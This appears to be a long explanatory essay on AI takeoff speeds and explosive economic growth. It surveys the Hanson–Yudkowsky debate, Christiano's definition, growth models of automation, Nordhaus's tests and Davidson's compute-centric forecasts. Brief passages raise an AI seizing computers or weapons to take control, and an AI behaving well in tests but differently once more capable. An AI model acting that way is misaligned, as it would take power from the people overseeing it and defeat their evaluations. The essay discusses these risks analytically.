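The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 his group could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it never became radically more productive, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools didn't speed up his team enough to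 produce the next improvement, and didn't change the team's brains. The example shows that a head start in a powerful technology isn't enough, but it doesn't test an AI that can redesign its own thinking.

In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson applied the same idea to insects. He thinks their intelligence lies largely in handling many small, messy problems robustly, and that researchers couldn't yet reproduce all of it even if they tried. If AI ability also consists of many separate skills like these, no single discovery will supply it.

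*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson gives fifteen objections to a local explosion. Hanson says that in sixty years of AI research, a system's high-level design mattered only modestly to its performance, and that a few geniuses don't account for most research progress. He also argues that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing culture. If he is right, a modest difference in brains could have had enormous effects once it made sharing possible, and Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence is less informative about the returns to intelligence itself. But Hanson gives little argument for each point in the passage, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who found that the studies it cites offer weaker support than the wording suggests.

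Trade makes a runaway project even harder. A firm that hides its discoveries gives up the money from selling them, and it has to compete with firms that can copy or buy from one another. Hanson said in the debate that the world's output is about ten billion times one person's. A system that started with one person's output would need to double about 33 times to match the world's. To do that in three months, it would have to double about every three days while everyone else was innovating too. Yudkowsky wouldn't accept output as the measure, because an AI might gain a great deal of ability before it sold anything.

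Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. Yudkowsky had written that innovations such as sex and science, which improve the process of improvement, begin new epochs in which everything goes faster. Hanson replied that neither writing nor scientific thinking seems to have caused the speed-ups that came with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said he had been overinterpreted, since he was thinking about the design of new things, not population or output. Hanson then asked why a future innovation of this kind should cause a speed-up if past ones had not. This is a good question, though there is no past example of a mind that could rewrite itself.

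Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky won the other over, but Yudkowsky partly changed his mind. In his 2013 paper, he says that he was persuaded that many AIs improving together was at least thinkable, both by Hanson's argument and by the fact that chess programs had improved faster once programmers began sharing code. He still expected a single winner.

### Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived Hanson's side of the argument with a measure that doesn't require defining intelligence. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's summary of his later dispute with Yudkowsky, Christiano expects world output to complete a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. A four-year doubling requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with 100 percent for a one-year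 doubling.

Suppose output grows by 10, 15, 22 and 30 percent in successive years, which doubles it in four years. If it doubles again in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as slow. If output instead grows by 4 percent in each of the first four years and then doubles in the fifth, the takeoff counts as fast. The slow takeoff is slow only by comparison, since growth averages 19 percent over its first four years.

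Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so someone will usually build it first. AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would transform the economy and military power. A slow takeoff would therefore bring large effects earlier, and the most powerful system would appear in a world that weaker systems had already changed.

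Yudkowsky's reactor example suggests where this could fail. A pile with k just below 1 is only slightly worse than one with k just above 1, but its reaction dies out while the other's grows. If AI has such a threshold, the version just short of it may have little effect on output. The two sides disagree about whether AI that is almost good enough is almost as useful as AI that is good enough. Christiano isn't certain of his answer, and the Astral Codex Ten summary puts his probability of a fast takeoff at about one third.

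Output can also be a late signal. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to using it to measure takeoff. AI takes time to spread through the economy, and an AI that seized computers or weapons could take control before it had added much to production. The economy could therefore look normal by Christiano's measure when a takeoff was well under way.

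### What current evidence can show

The AI industry of 2025 and 2026 has features of both scenarios. The leading projects are few and keep much of their research private, as in Yudkowsky's local case. But they are large companies, not the small hidden team Hanson ridiculed, and they sell access to broadly similar systems, which fits Hanson's picture better. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, made AI general faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. Those gains came mostly from human researchers and more computing power, not from an AI rewriting itself.

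Frequent changes at the top of public model rankings would be evidence for Hanson's view, because they would mean that rivals can still catch up. But public rankings leave out models that companies have built and not released. The rankings are also imprecise. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. Once several models score near the maximum, a ranking can't show how far apart they are.

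A similar caution applies to open models, which anyone can download and run. If they trail the best private models by a few months, knowledge is spreading quickly at today's pace of progress. But how much a lead matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower if ability doubles every year, 64 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. A short lag is therefore reassuring only if it shrinks as progress speeds up. That could happen if followers use fast AI to copy the leader, but not if they have to wait for chips or can't find out what the leader did.

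The share of AI research that AI does bears more directly on Yudkowsky's feedback loop. The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes is a narrower measure, because research also involves choosing questions, running experiments and judging results. Even if AI did 80 percent of the research, the work would speed up at most fivefold if the remaining 20 percent took as long as before. And if every laboratory had the same tools, all of them would speed up together, so a high share would be consistent with either a local takeoff or an economy-wide one.

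Sarma and colleagues nevertheless call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of that research. The laboratories can best measure this, but competition gives them reasons not to publish the results.

### Why the answer matters for risk

In a local takeoff, the outcome depends mainly on one system's goals and on how careful its builders were. Outsiders might see little before the system was too powerful to stop. Hanson suggested testing AIs as they approached human level and slowing development where necessary. Yudkowsky answered that good behaviour in those tests wouldn't guarantee good behaviour later, when the system was far more capable and its situation had changed. If he is right, gradual progress helps only when researchers use the extra time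 to find a better safeguard than testing.

With many actors, one bad system is less likely to determine the whole outcome, and rivals can restrain it to some degree. Hanson's proposals for this case include sharing information and having competing projects buy shares in one another, so that the losers also gain if one project succeeds. Governments would also see changes they could respond to, though they might not have much time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession.

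An economy-wide takeoff could still go badly for people. Yudkowsky points out that AIs might share improvements freely among themselves while human brains couldn't use them. Humans would then resemble a poor country that foreign investors can't enter. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, an interview published by the writer Richard Hanania, Hanson doubts foom but still expects artificial life to rule the Earth eventually, with values unlike ours.

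## When automation makes growth explode, and what holds it back

Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very fast change once machines could do human work. Growth theorists have also studied the earlier stage, when machines do most tasks and people do the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) is a widely cited treatment that became a chapter in the NBER's 2019 volume on AI. Charles Jones, who introduced the ideas equation, co-wrote it. The paper models AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, which lets the three economists check their assumptions against the history of growth.

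### Automating the production of goods

They start from a model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, and an automated task uses capital where it used to need labour. Capital's share of income then equals the weight of the automated tasks, and in the long run

growth of output per person = growth of technology / (1 − capital's share).

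In this model, output per person grows at the rate of technology growth divided by labor's share of income. Better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output in machines, and the machines raise output again. If technology grows at 1 percent a year, output per person grows at 1.5 percent when capital earns a third of income, 2 percent when it earns half and 4 percent when it earns three quarters. But machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so growth and capital's share should both have kept rising. This contradicts the Kaldor facts, which hold that both have been roughly stable over the long run.

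Aghion and colleagues fix the model by setting the elasticity below 1. This introduces cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its prices fall. If customers don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, the industry's share of spending shrinks, and industries whose productivity hardly improves take a larger share. Agriculture's share has shrunk this way, as has manufacturing's in many countries. In the model, the tasks that people still do gain share for the same reason.

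Further automation works in the opposite direction. If machines do a fraction m of all tasks, K is capital, L is labour and the elasticity is 0.5, then

capital's share / labour's share = (m / (1 − m))² / (K / L).

Suppose machines do half the tasks and the ratio of capital to labor (K/L) is 2. Capital then earns a third of income. If K/L doubles and machines take on no new tasks, their products become so cheap that capital's share drops to a fifth. If machines expand from 50 to 59 percent of tasks as the ratio doubles, capital's share stays at a third.

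Growth can be steady if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, output per person eventually grows at twice that rate, so automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces 2 percent growth. Starting from no automation, machines would do about 63 percent of tasks after a century and 95 percent after three centuries. In the paper's simulation of such a path, capital's share of income levels off at around a third. People keep earning the other two thirds from a shrinking set of tasks, because those tasks are essential and expensive.

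This result holds only if automation is the sole form of technical progress and doesn't outpace investment. If the machines also keep getting better, as farm machinery did from plough to tractor to combine harvester, growth, capital's share, or both generally rise. In a second simulation, technology improves by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then accelerates for 150 years, until the simulation stops further automation. A third simulation alternates 30 years of automation with 30-year pauses and somewhat resembles recent American history. Aghion and colleagues say economists don't yet know enough about how automation proceeds to choose among such assumptions.

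If machines take over every task, labour drops out of the model, and output is the level of technology, B, times capital. Growth is then

growth of technology + (investment rate × B) − depreciation rate.

Suppose people invest 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, technology grows at 1 percent a year, and a unit of capital initially produces a third of a unit of output a year. Output grows at 4.3 percent a year at first, 12.7 percent after 70 years, when B has doubled, and 29 percent after 140 years. This is a Type I explosion, with output finite at every date. With these invented numbers, an economy that needs no workers still takes more than a century to approach 30 percent growth, because technology still grows at only 1 percent a year.

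### Automating the search for ideas

Research also consists of tasks, such as finding data, running experiments and solving equations. Suppose AI takes over some of these tasks but never takes over any more. If the elasticity is below 1, the researchers doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. Technology gets a one-time boost, but its long-run growth rate stays the same as long as φ, the effect of past ideas on the search for new ones, is below 1.

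If AI instead keeps taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks, researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so each one gets more people even if the total number of researchers never grows. With φ at 0.5, an elasticity of 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, automating 0.5 percent of the remaining research tasks each year makes technology grow by 2 percent a year. Doubling the pace of automation doubles growth to 4 percent but doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely.

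This calculation assumes that capital grows fast enough to equip all the newly automated tasks, which it does if φ is above 0. If φ is −2.1, the Bloom estimate, machines become the scarce input, and automating research faster would add nothing to long-run growth.

When AI does all the research, capital replaces researchers in the ideas equation:

new ideas per year = K × B^φ.

If φ is above 0, growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date (a Type II explosion). If φ is 0, growth can be steady, and if φ is negative, growth slows unless the population keeps growing. This threshold is why Trammell and Korinek found only a modest gain from automating research when they used the Bloom estimate.

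Even if φ is positive, the singularity may be a long way off. Aghion and colleagues solve a simplified version in which technology's growth depends only on its current level. If technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, it becomes infinite after 50/φ years, which is 50 years if φ is 1, 100 years if φ is 0.5, and 500 years if φ is 0.1.

An elasticity of exactly 1 allows a singularity without full automation. Let m be the fraction of goods tasks that machines do and r the fraction of research tasks, and suppose that doubling technology doubles the output from given inputs. The condition for a singularity is

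r / ((1 − m) × (1 − φ)) > 1.

If m and r are equal, machines must do more than a third of the tasks when φ is 0.5, more than half when φ is 0, and more than 76 percent when φ is −2.1. The last step of the published proof was wrong, but the result stands. Charles Jones notes on his own copy of the chapter that Philip Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof.

| What machines take over | Other conditions | Long-run result |
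|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction of the remaining goods tasks each year | Elasticity below 1, no other technical progress | Steady growth |
| All goods tasks | Technology keeps improving | Type I explosion |
| Some research tasks, once | Elasticity below 1, φ below 1 | Higher output, same growth rate |
| A constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year | Elasticity below 1, φ between 0 and 1 | Faster but steady growth |
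| All research tasks | φ above 0 | Type II explosion |
| Enough goods and research tasks | Elasticity of 1 | Type II explosion |

Aghion and colleagues find that when the elasticity is below 1, growth explodes only if machines do every task. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that this result depends on what sets the pace of automation. He applies their task model to AI research, with computing power in place of capital, and lets the share of tasks left to humans shrink as AI improves. That share never reaches zero, but progress can still explode if the share shrinks fast enough and AI's output per unit of computing power also rises enough.

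### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Yale economist William Nordhaus looks in American data for signs of explosive growth. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, a much lower threshold than infinite output.

In his model, people work with "information capital", such as computers and software. He simulates an economy in which this capital gets 10 percent better each year and has an elasticity of substitution with labour of 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years. In year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though nearly all income goes to capital. Wages collapsed in Hanson's model because a machine could fill a person's job completely. At an elasticity of 1.25, people remain useful enough that a tiny share of an enormous output still makes them rich.

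The simulation suggested what to look for. Nordhaus ran one test on consumer demand and six on production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that are getting cheaper | Up to 89 types of consumer spending, 1929–2012 | It shifted slightly towards goods that were getting dearer | Failed |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Private business, 1949–2014 | It averaged 1.3 percent a year and was slightly lower after 1990 | Failed |
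| Capital's share of income rises | Whole economy and non-farm business, 1948–2013 | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Passed, with a singularity around 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | The decline slowed from 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s to 0.5 percent | Failed |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | The ratio of capital to output fell slightly | Failed |
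| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8 to 6.4 percent | Passed, with a singularity more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth accelerates | Whole economy, 1960–2013 | It slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent | Failed |

The date of 2100 comes from the simulation, where growth passes 20 percent a year once capital's share reaches 80 percent. Starting from about 40 percent and rising 0.47 points a year, the share would reach that level in roughly 85 years. Nordhaus allows 20 years either way, but this understates how much the estimate depends on the year from which the trend is measured. He also measured the trend from 1990, and at that pace of about 0.2 points a year, the rise would take around 200 years. He also notes that some analysts attribute much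 of the rise in capital's share to housing or faulty measurement, which would have nothing to do with computers.

Official statistics might miss some of the gains from information technology, especially free online services. Nordhaus answers that if companies benefit from such services, the gains appear in those companies' output. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5 percent of output. He calculates that if the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, which he regards as an upper bound, the error in overall growth would be 0.025 points. The correct product is 0.25 points, which is noticeable beside average productivity growth of 1.3 percent but far too small to hide an acceleration toward 20 percent.

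### Whether later data change the results

Nordhaus (2021) still tentatively concluded that the singularity was not near, and suggested that the tests could serve as early warnings. The data files published with the article are dated 2014 to 2019, so his results describe the economy before generative AI spread.

More recent figures give little reason to change the results for productivity or capital's share. The American baseline that Korinek and colleagues adopted in 2026 has TFP growth of 1 percent a year, below Nordhaus's long-run average, and a capital share of 40 percent. But these figures are inputs to a scenario, not new results from the tests. Heavy spending on AI equipment would probably show up first in the share of information capital, so that test could turn more positive during an investment boom even if the equipment added little to output. In the demand test, the pattern after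 1990 had already leaned towards the goods that were getting cheaper, though not by a statistically significant amount.

The tests could also miss an approaching explosion. Nordhaus built them around an elasticity above 1, where capital's share of income rises well before growth explodes. When the elasticity is below 1, as Aghion and colleagues assume, capital's share can stay near a third while machines take over 95 percent of tasks. If AI then quickly learned the last few tasks, growth could jump with little earlier change in income shares. The failed tests are therefore good evidence that no explosion was under way in the early 2010s, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI became able to do everything.

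### Arguments for explosive growth and the replies

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, examines whether the long record of steady growth makes an explosion too unlikely to take seriously. Another researcher had put the chance of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Those estimates would have to be wrong if economists had strong reasons to expect world output to keep growing at about 3 percent a year until 2100. Davidson concludes that economics provides no good reason to dismiss explosive growth, though this doesn't show that such growth is probable.

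The case for explosive growth relies on increasing returns. Any number of factories can use an idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers and machines can double its output with the ideas it already has, and any extra ideas raise output further. Slow growth in the number of workers now limits this process, and AI workers would remove that limit, as ems do in Hanson's scenario. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weigh this case against the objections in their 2023 review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*.

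**Tasks that need people.** The usual argument against explosive growth is that some tasks will stay with humans and these weak links will limit output, but that limit may be very high. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold if machines supplied 90 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities and all workers moved to the other 10 percent. Over 20 years, that would be growth of 26 percent a year. Even automating 73 percent of tasks could raise output fourteenfold, roughly equal to a decade of 30 percent annual growth. Weak links therefore rule out infinite output more firmly than they rule out a decade or two of explosive growth. These figures are upper bounds, because machines cost money and people need time to change jobs.

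How much the weak links hold back growth depends on the elasticity and on how fast machines take over tasks. Historical income shares offer some evidence about that speed. If capital's share stayed constant while capital per worker grew by 2 percent a year, the formula for income shares with an elasticity of 0.5 implies that the ratio of automated to human tasks grew by 1 percent a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) also uses a task-automation model to study AI and growth. However, past rates may be a poor guide to AI. Charles Jones accepts in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that there is a case for thinking "this time is different", because automating intelligence arguably has broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did.

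**Ideas that are hard to find.** Full automation would remove the human bottleneck in research, but it wouldn't make the undiscovered ideas themselves easier to find. Part of the difficulty comes from human limits, since each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. An AI that could absorb far more knowledge might escape this burden. It would still face fishing out, where the easiest ideas are found first and the rest are harder to find. Aghion and colleagues compare AI's arrival to replacing the fishermen without restocking the pond. The Bloom estimate of φ doesn't separate the two causes, so it may be too pessimistic for AI research, but nobody knows by how much.

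If an AI could improve thinking without limit but could barely improve some essential physical process, that process would determine growth. Computers became roughly a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further improvement. Economic growth didn't accelerate over that period, which Aghion and colleagues treat as a possible warning about superintelligence.

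Nordhaus is more optimistic about materials and energy. He calculates that the power needed for a given rate of computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, an early electronic computer, so production can sometimes grow enormously without using more resources. But computation is an unusually favourable example, because engineers can't shrink a house or a harvest the way they can shrink a transistor. His calculation therefore doesn't settle how far physical production could expand.

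**Incentives to innovate.** An inventor earns money only until a better product replaces the invention. Aghion and colleagues model a case in which machines do the first step of each innovation and people must do the second. If the machines are so fast that each innovation replaces the last almost at once, the human step is no longer profitable, and growth tapers off. Public funding or prizes might keep people doing the second step, and the problem disappears if machines can do both.

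**Regulation.** In these models, a law that requires a doctor to approve every prescription has the same effect as a machine's inability to prescribe. Slow permits for power stations and factories would also hold back the investment that explosive growth needs. But countries might not all restrict AI equally. If an economy with 5 percent of world output grew at 30 percent a year while the rest grew at 2 percent, it would match the rest of the world combined in about 12 years. Other governments would come under pressure to loosen their own rules. They might also try to stop that economy's growth by restricting exports of chips or machinery, which would work best if only a few countries could make them.

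## Models of a fast takeoff

Growth theory shows when automated research makes progress accelerate, but not how far today's AI is from automating research or how many years that would take. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report for Coefficient Giving defended the possibility of explosive growth, later built a model to estimate this. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he models how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

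He weights each task by what people earned for doing it in 2020. Part of a plumber's work counts as cognitive, because finding the fault and choosing a repair take thought. "Readily" means that firms would profit from using AI for the task and could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized them. Automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion and workers received roughly half of it. Both milestones concern what AI could do, so AI might reach them before employers had replaced many people.

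### The distance to full automation

Davidson measures progress by "effective compute", which is the computation used in the largest training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If new algorithms can train an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute doubles. It has three parts:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent on the run

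Davidson's best guess was that 10³⁶ operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, would be enough to train AI for all cognitive tasks using the algorithms of 2020. The largest training run he cites had used 3 × 10²⁴, about 330 billion times fewer. He took his range of estimates from biological anchors, an earlier forecasting framework that compares AI training with the computation done by brains and by evolution.

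Davidson guessed that AI for 20 percent of tasks would need 10³² operations, so the gap to full automation is a factor of 10,000. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he thought two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make it a factor of about 90,000. He derived a smaller gap, about 100, from human brains. A brain 10 percent larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points if the trend continued that far, an extrapolation he called heroic.

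The gap may also be smaller because it is hard to automate only part of a job. If a firm has to redesign a whole job before AI can take over any of it, AI that can readily do a fifth of all tasks may be only slightly weaker than AI that can do everything. Davidson considered any gap from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible.

### Investment and automated research

Companies can spend more on a training run by buying more chips or by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years once investors recognised what AI was worth. He expected the share used for the largest run to triple each year until it reached a limit.

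In his simplest calculation, the rising share quickly covers one of the four factors of ten in the gap. More spending, better chips and better algorithms cover the other three at about 0.4 factors of ten a year, so the whole takeoff lasts about eight years.

To project progress in chips and algorithms, Davidson fitted the ideas equation to past research spending. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research was associated with about five doublings of computation per dollar. For software, each doubling of spending was associated with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

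Davidson then added the feedback from automated research. When AI takes over half the tasks in research, people can focus on the other half, which doubles output. If AI workers then become unlimited, output can reach eight times its original level. Automating 75 percent of tasks multiplies output by between 4 and 64, depending on the number of AI workers. The eightfold and 64-fold figures depend on an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. This is somewhat higher than the 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, so the tasks people still do hold back output less. Equipment also limits output. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI workers with no extra machines or buildings would raise world output only about sixfold.

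| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple sum of human investment | about 8 years |
| Full model without AI doing any research or other work | about 12 years |
| Full model with automation | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varying inputs | about 3 years |

The last figure is lower than the best-guess run's for two reasons. First, a run in which full automation is easy can't also have a very wide gap, which reduces the typical gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. Second, AI research is easier to automate than other work in some runs. Among runs that reach full automation by 2100, the middle 80 percent have takeoffs lasting between 0.8 and 12.5 years. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept the median of three years for his own forecast and widened the range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

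### Which inputs matter most, and what has happened since

The length of the takeoff depends most on how much computation full automation requires. If the requirement is low, the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a company can scale it up quickly. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

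The gap between 20 and 100 percent automation is the second most important factor. For a given total requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI starts speeding up research earlier. The next most important factors are how much researchers duplicate one another's work when more of them work at once, and the returns to software research.

Davidson also uses the model to argue against a takeoff lasting decades. If AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to output, companies would spend far more on training runs, and the AI would speed up research. Companies would then reach full automation within about ten years, unless it required an extreme amount of computation. This argument is persuasive if companies can quickly turn AI's abilities into revenue, which the model assumes by including no delay between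 developing AI and using it.

Davidson points out that the same assumption makes its growth figures too high. In the median run, world output is doubling every 2.4 years when full automation is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson compares such changes with the five doublings of world output since 1913, each of which took more than half as long as the one before. He expected the doubling time to fall to a third or a quarter of its previous length a couple of times during takeoff. That could count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

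Since 2023, forecasts of full automation by AI have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from compute-centric models and prediction markets are now in the 2030s. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. Developers also now routinely let a trained model run for longer on a problem to make up for less training, a practice that Davidson expected to speed up progress.

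It is harder to tell whether the takeoff in Davidson's model has begun. He acknowledged that nobody has a straightforward way to measure the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI can do. A reader of his summary on the forum LessWrong, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, posted a run of the model in which AI automated 4 percent of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026. Tadepalli notes that there is still no agreed way to measure this, and that the leading developers each report different statistics. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to compare such models with actual events, as climate scientists and macroeconomists do with theirs. For Davidson's model, these institutions could start with inputs such as chip spending and software progress, which are easier to observe than its milestones.

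### Investment as a choice

Davidson's model assumes that investment speeds up once AI can readily automate about 6 percent of tasks, and he calls his assumptions about this "hacky". In *GATE* (2025), investment instead depends on conditions inside the model. GATE comes from Epoch AI, the research organisation that had also programmed Davidson's model. GATE is an integrated assessment model, the type climate economists use to connect emissions, temperature and output. It connects computing power, task automation and a semi-endogenous growth model.

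The difference matters because investment can rise above or fall below its past trend. Suppose $1 trillion of chips would let AI do work worth $300 billion a year after running costs and wear. That 30 percent return would attract far more money than the past trend in spending would predict. But if building all that capacity in one year doubled its price, the return would fall to 15 percent. Economists call the extra expense of building quickly an adjustment cost, and GATE includes it.

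The supply of savings also limits investment. In standard models of optimal saving, people who expect to be much richer next year want to spend more today, so they lend only at high interest rates. Under a common assumption about preferences, expected consumption growth of 30 percent a year adds 30 percentage points to the interest rate. An approaching boom can therefore raise both the return on chips and the cost of borrowing to buy them. Wages also affect the incentive to invest, because employers gain more from automating a task when the people who do it are highly paid.

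GATE has an interactive version in which users choose the parameters and policies, so each run is a scenario. Such a model can show how much investment would be worthwhile if its assumptions were true. If real investors doubted those assumptions, or could not get enough credit or electricity, AI would arrive later than in the model.

### When software improves itself

In both models, chips, budgets and algorithms improve together. Software improvements alone might also sustain an acceleration, and this could happen much faster because it would not require building factories.

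Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers therefore need

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

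times as long. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, and progress slows.

How much this matters depends on how fast the process is at the start. Davidson expected the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less, and the table uses one month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
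|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.33 | 51 months | about 300 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 2.52 | 0.66 | 2.6 months | 2.9 months |

When r is above 1, the doublings end in a singularity, which comes after about nine months if r is 1.2. But crossing that threshold makes little difference to the early gains. Software becomes 32 times as efficient in 5.9 months if r is 0.9 and in 4.4 months if r is 1.1. A government concerned about the first year would need to know the length of the first doubling as much as the value of r.

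The calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful work. If they partly duplicate one another's work, the doubling times shorten or lengthen more gradually, but the threshold stays at 1.

### Feedback between research fields

The 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues extends this reasoning to many fields at once. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the step that lets the ideas equation produce acceleration. If A is the efficiency of AI software and C is the amount of computing power, the supply of AI researchers is C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

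improvement in software per year = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

Here δ is a constant, λ is the exponent on research input as before, and β is 1 − φ, so a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. With computing power fixed, growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above 1, which requires λ > β. Since r = λ/β in this model, this is again the condition r > 1. Bloom's estimate for the whole economy, φ = −2.1, implies an r of only about a third.

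Davidson and colleagues add an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI does all the research on software and chips. A doubling of software efficiency provides enough research for 0.7 further doublings of software efficiency and 0.4 doublings of chip performance. A doubling of chip performance likewise leads to 0.7 further doublings of chip performance and 0.4 of software efficiency. If both double, each gains another 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 doublings, so growth accelerates, although neither field could sustain it alone. If the cross-effects were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the total would be 0.9 and growth would slow.

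In a second, economic loop, better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. If this added another 0.2 doublings in the slower example, the total would reach 1.1 and growth would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues derive a condition of this form, in which growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research.

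They also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other fields, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Weak links don't prevent this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. The six years start once software research is fully automated, so the simulation doesn't predict when that will happen.

The 5 percent figure is surprising because it suggests that humans could still do most of the economy's research during an explosion. It also makes the result depend on how strongly software progress affects other fields. Better algorithms clearly help chip designers but may do less for a drug company that has to wait years for clinical trials.

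Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress. It gives about 50 percent for software alone, about 65 percent for improvements in chip technology alone, and about 80 percent for producing more chips. The estimates draw on then-unpublished mathematical work by two of the paper's co-authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The more likely loops are also slower, since a company can copy a better algorithm in minutes but may need years to build a chip factory.

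### How large are the returns to software research?

In principle, r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research. In 2023 Davidson assumed that efficiency for training the most capable AI doubled every 2.5 years, or grew by about 28 percent a year. His estimate of 1.25 therefore implies that cumulative research grew by about 22 percent a year. Elsewhere in the report, he says AI software doubles roughly every year, which would give an r of about 3.1 with the same growth in research. Differences in measurement alone can therefore move the estimate from slightly above the threshold to far above it.

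Tadepalli's more recent estimate separates efficiency from capability, which r combines. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. A model with only one measure of research output implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than the field's best scientist, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

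In his model, progress explodes only if both of these conditions hold:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

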